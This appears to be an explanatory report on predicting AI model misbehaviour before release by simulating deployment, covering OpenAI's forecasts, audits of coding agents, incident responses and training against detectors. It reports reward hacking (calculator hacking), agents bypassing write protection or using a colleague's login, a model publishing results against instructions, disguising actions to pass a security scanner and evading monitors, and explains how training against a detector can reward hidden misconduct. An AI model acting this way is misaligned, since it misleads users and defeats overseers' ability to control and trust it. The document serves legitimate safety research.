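The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI considers the large changes more important, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them. Judging the simulation on those 11 categories also favours it, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each.

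Rates can also vary a lot while a single model is in use. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to its released models may explain some of this. The researchers drew messages from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might work better.

OpenAI recorded its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and recorded new forecasts on 20 April, the day before the team first looked at the real results. The table shows these later forecasts. The team could not have fitted them to the results, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

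OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7. The paper also reports that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In the first section's example, an agent obeyed an attack in four of a million sessions, or one in 250,000, which is already too rare. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberately difficult tests to look for rare but serious failures.

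### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool but behaves as if it had run a search. For example, a user who asks for a city's population density might get an answer that seems to come from a web search, when the model has only divided one number from memory by another.

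*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explains that GPT-5.1 learned to call its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. Training had evidently rewarded the use of the tool even when the model looked nothing up. OpenAI classes this behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, as reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring system used in training. In GPT-5.4's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

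OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that release and found that their automated audit would have revealed the problem beforehand. This is encouraging because the new model could show the behaviour even if the old conversations did not contain it, but it is only one success, and the problem was fairly common.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues infer that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 20 cases in the sample. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new problem that occurs at least ten times.

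The rate of calculator hacking more than tripled, from 11.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. The simulation had predicted a fall to 1.7, so anyone who relied on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved. In 700,000 replies, the real rate amounts to about 246 cases, compared with the 12 predicted.

To find out why some forecasts were so wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages that its users had sent after its release. Its simulated replies should have contained each problem about as often as its real ones did, so any large difference came from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that these flaws arose mainly because the simulation used different software from the software that serves real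 users, a mismatch they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Whether a model recognises the test

Models often recognise a test, and may behave better because of it. To check whether the simulation avoids this, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. Clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

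The researchers also looked for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In the traditional tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Calculator hacking involves one tool, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and outside services. OpenAI can't safely let an untested model repeat an old session on live systems, because the model might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Rebuilding all of those systems as they were at the time would also be impractical.

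Williams and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-5.4, make up the tool results. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn. The model that made up the results could use:

- the original session, so that it could give the same answer to the same tool call;
- a copy of the project's code from that time, where it could run commands that did not need the network;
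- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions;
- network services that it could read but not change.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. Without these four aids, it picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. However, the researchers had refined the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a stronger judge might still notice differences.

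OpenAI tested the simulation more directly by having GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions. The model misbehaved about as often as it had in the original sessions, with the difference roughly within the margin of error. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

Testing how a new model handles an old attack would require the original session. In the invented session, the new model would start from the developer's request and fetch the forum page again. A simulator with access to the original session could return the page with the planted sentence in it. Without that session, the simulator would probably make up an ordinary page, so the new model would not face the attack.

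OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra by running a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. Part of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to see.

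### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had with older models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would show a given problem more often 63.9% of the time.

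With GPT-5.1, the WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. But Sheahan and Carroll tested five models and found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of those six, and the close match for GPT-5.1 doesn't show that WildChat is reliable for the other five. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user, which makes them very different from an agent's work.

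Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning, which can show that a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error in forecasts of how often misaligned behaviour occurs rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty.

WildChat does allow comparisons between models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated system for testing models in invented scenarios. Both methods scored the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs. This agreement is surprising because Petri tests for much more serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary failures, such as false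 statements and poor judgement about when to refuse.

### Continuing real coding sessions

SWE-chat, whose sessions developers chose to publish, is a better public source for testing coding agents. Lim and Neo used 100 of its sessions for what they call continuation audits. They cut each session partway through and had a language model, the auditor, write the user's next messages and the tool results. The auditor steered the session towards a situation that might lead an agent to overstep. The model under test acted as the agent, and a judge assessed only its actions after the cut.

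They tested three models in three situations, which made 900 audits.

| Situation | Overeager action | Share of audits, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Changes files without being asked | 6% to 31% |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is nearby | Uses the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
| The agent needs to change a write-protected file | Gets around the protection | 87% to 94% |

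The auditor deliberately set up each situation, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The rates for the colleague's login may be too low, because in some audits the agent never came across it.

An agent might reasonably mistake a file's write protection for a technical fault, so Lim and Neo repeated that test with a written rule against changing write-protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

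The continued sessions were about as realistic as the originals. When a judge compared each kind with other real sessions, it picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time and the original 43% of the time. It picked scenarios that an auditor invented from scratch 29% of the time. The comparison used only ten original sessions, and the judge, the auditor and one of the tested models were all DeepSeek models. The original agent was always Claude, so the tested models may have noticed that they had not written the earlier part of the session.

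### From an incident to a repair

OpenAI has real incidents from its own agents to work from. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. When the model met restrictions that had stopped earlier models, it often kept looking for ways around them. In one case, it published results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. In another, it disguised its actions to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour.

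OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can pause the agent and alert the user. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect, too.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By the time of the report, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

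OpenAI did not publish numbers for the replay. It acknowledges that the model may act differently each time, partly because the original conditions are hard to reproduce, so one harmless replay doesn't prove the problem is gone. The test also used the kind of incidents OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards, and it measured how much misconduct the safeguards caught, not whether the model attempted less of it.

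The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and reporting the incidents but thinks the fix doesn't solve the central problem. Mowshowitz doubts that the model misbehaved mainly because it forgot its instructions. The scanner case supports this doubt, because the model openly said it was trying to get around the scanner. Mowshowitz also warns that continuing to train such a model could teach it to hide its misconduct.

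### Whether repairs carry over to new situations

A model can learn to pass a test without behaving better elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model directly on cases like those in a test. Its score on that test improved, but its results in separate audits did not.

Less direct training carried over better to new situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

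If these results apply to OpenAI's model, its training in remembering instructions should carry over better than training on the incidents themselves, because remembering instructions is useful in any long session. OpenAI says better results on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures.

GPT-6 Astra improved unevenly on OpenAI's tests. On a test that imitates the conditions of an earlier security incident, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with Astra. In more realistic work environments, it fell only by a factor of two or three. OpenAI may have fixed the known failure more thoroughly than related ones, or Astra may have recognised the first test as a test more easily.

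### Training a model against its own detector

Developers could also use a detector directly in training, by lowering the model's reward whenever the detector flags a session. This would reward the model equally for behaving better and for misbehaving in ways the detector misses.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 sessions, and a detector with no false alarms flags 80 of them. After the model is trained further, the detector flags only eight.

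| | Sessions with misbehaviour | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| After training, if the model behaves better | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| After training, if the model avoids the detector | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The number of flags alone can't show which of these happened. The formula that corrects a flag rate for errors would not help, because it depends on the detector's recall, which training may have changed. With the old recall of 80%, it would give an estimate of ten bad sessions in both cases.

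A weaker form of the problem can arise even if the model never receives a reward from the detector. If developers train several versions of a model and release the one the detector flags least often, they may end up choosing the version whose misbehaviour is hardest to detect.

Williams and colleagues also note, about OpenAI's forecasts, that many of the checks rely on reasoning that openly reveals what a model intends, and that future models may learn to obscure it.

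### What held-out logs can test

To check a repair, a provider can keep some logs out of training and use them only for tests. Holding out whole incidents, or every incident after a certain date, works better than choosing logs at random. Suppose the provider finds 40 sessions that sent data to the same address, trains a model on a random 20, and tests it on the rest. The test sessions would contain almost the same attack as the training sessions, so the result would look too good, as it did in Fomin's tests of injection detectors.

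The provider also needs people, or a detector that wasn't used in training, to judge the new replies. A model that has learned to avoid a detector will probably avoid it on held-out cases too.

Held-out logs also become less useful each time developers change the model in response to the results, because they fit it a little more closely to those cases. Developers then need new incidents, and there may not be many. Even if a model fails on none of 30 held-out incidents, its true failure rate on similar incidents could be as high as about 10%.

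OpenAI describes training the model on synthetic prompt injections written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The model learns to resist these malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. On GPT-Red's tests with instructions planted in outside content, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both training and testing, which may make Astra look more secure than it is. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests are more independent because half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training.

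Most injections on the public web would probably add little to this training, because they are copies of a few dozen templates that models rarely obey. The bug report that apparently compromised Cline would be more useful because it looked like a routine setup step. Developers could write variations of it for training, but they might learn more by keeping it out of training and testing whether a model trained only on synthetic attacks can resist a real one.
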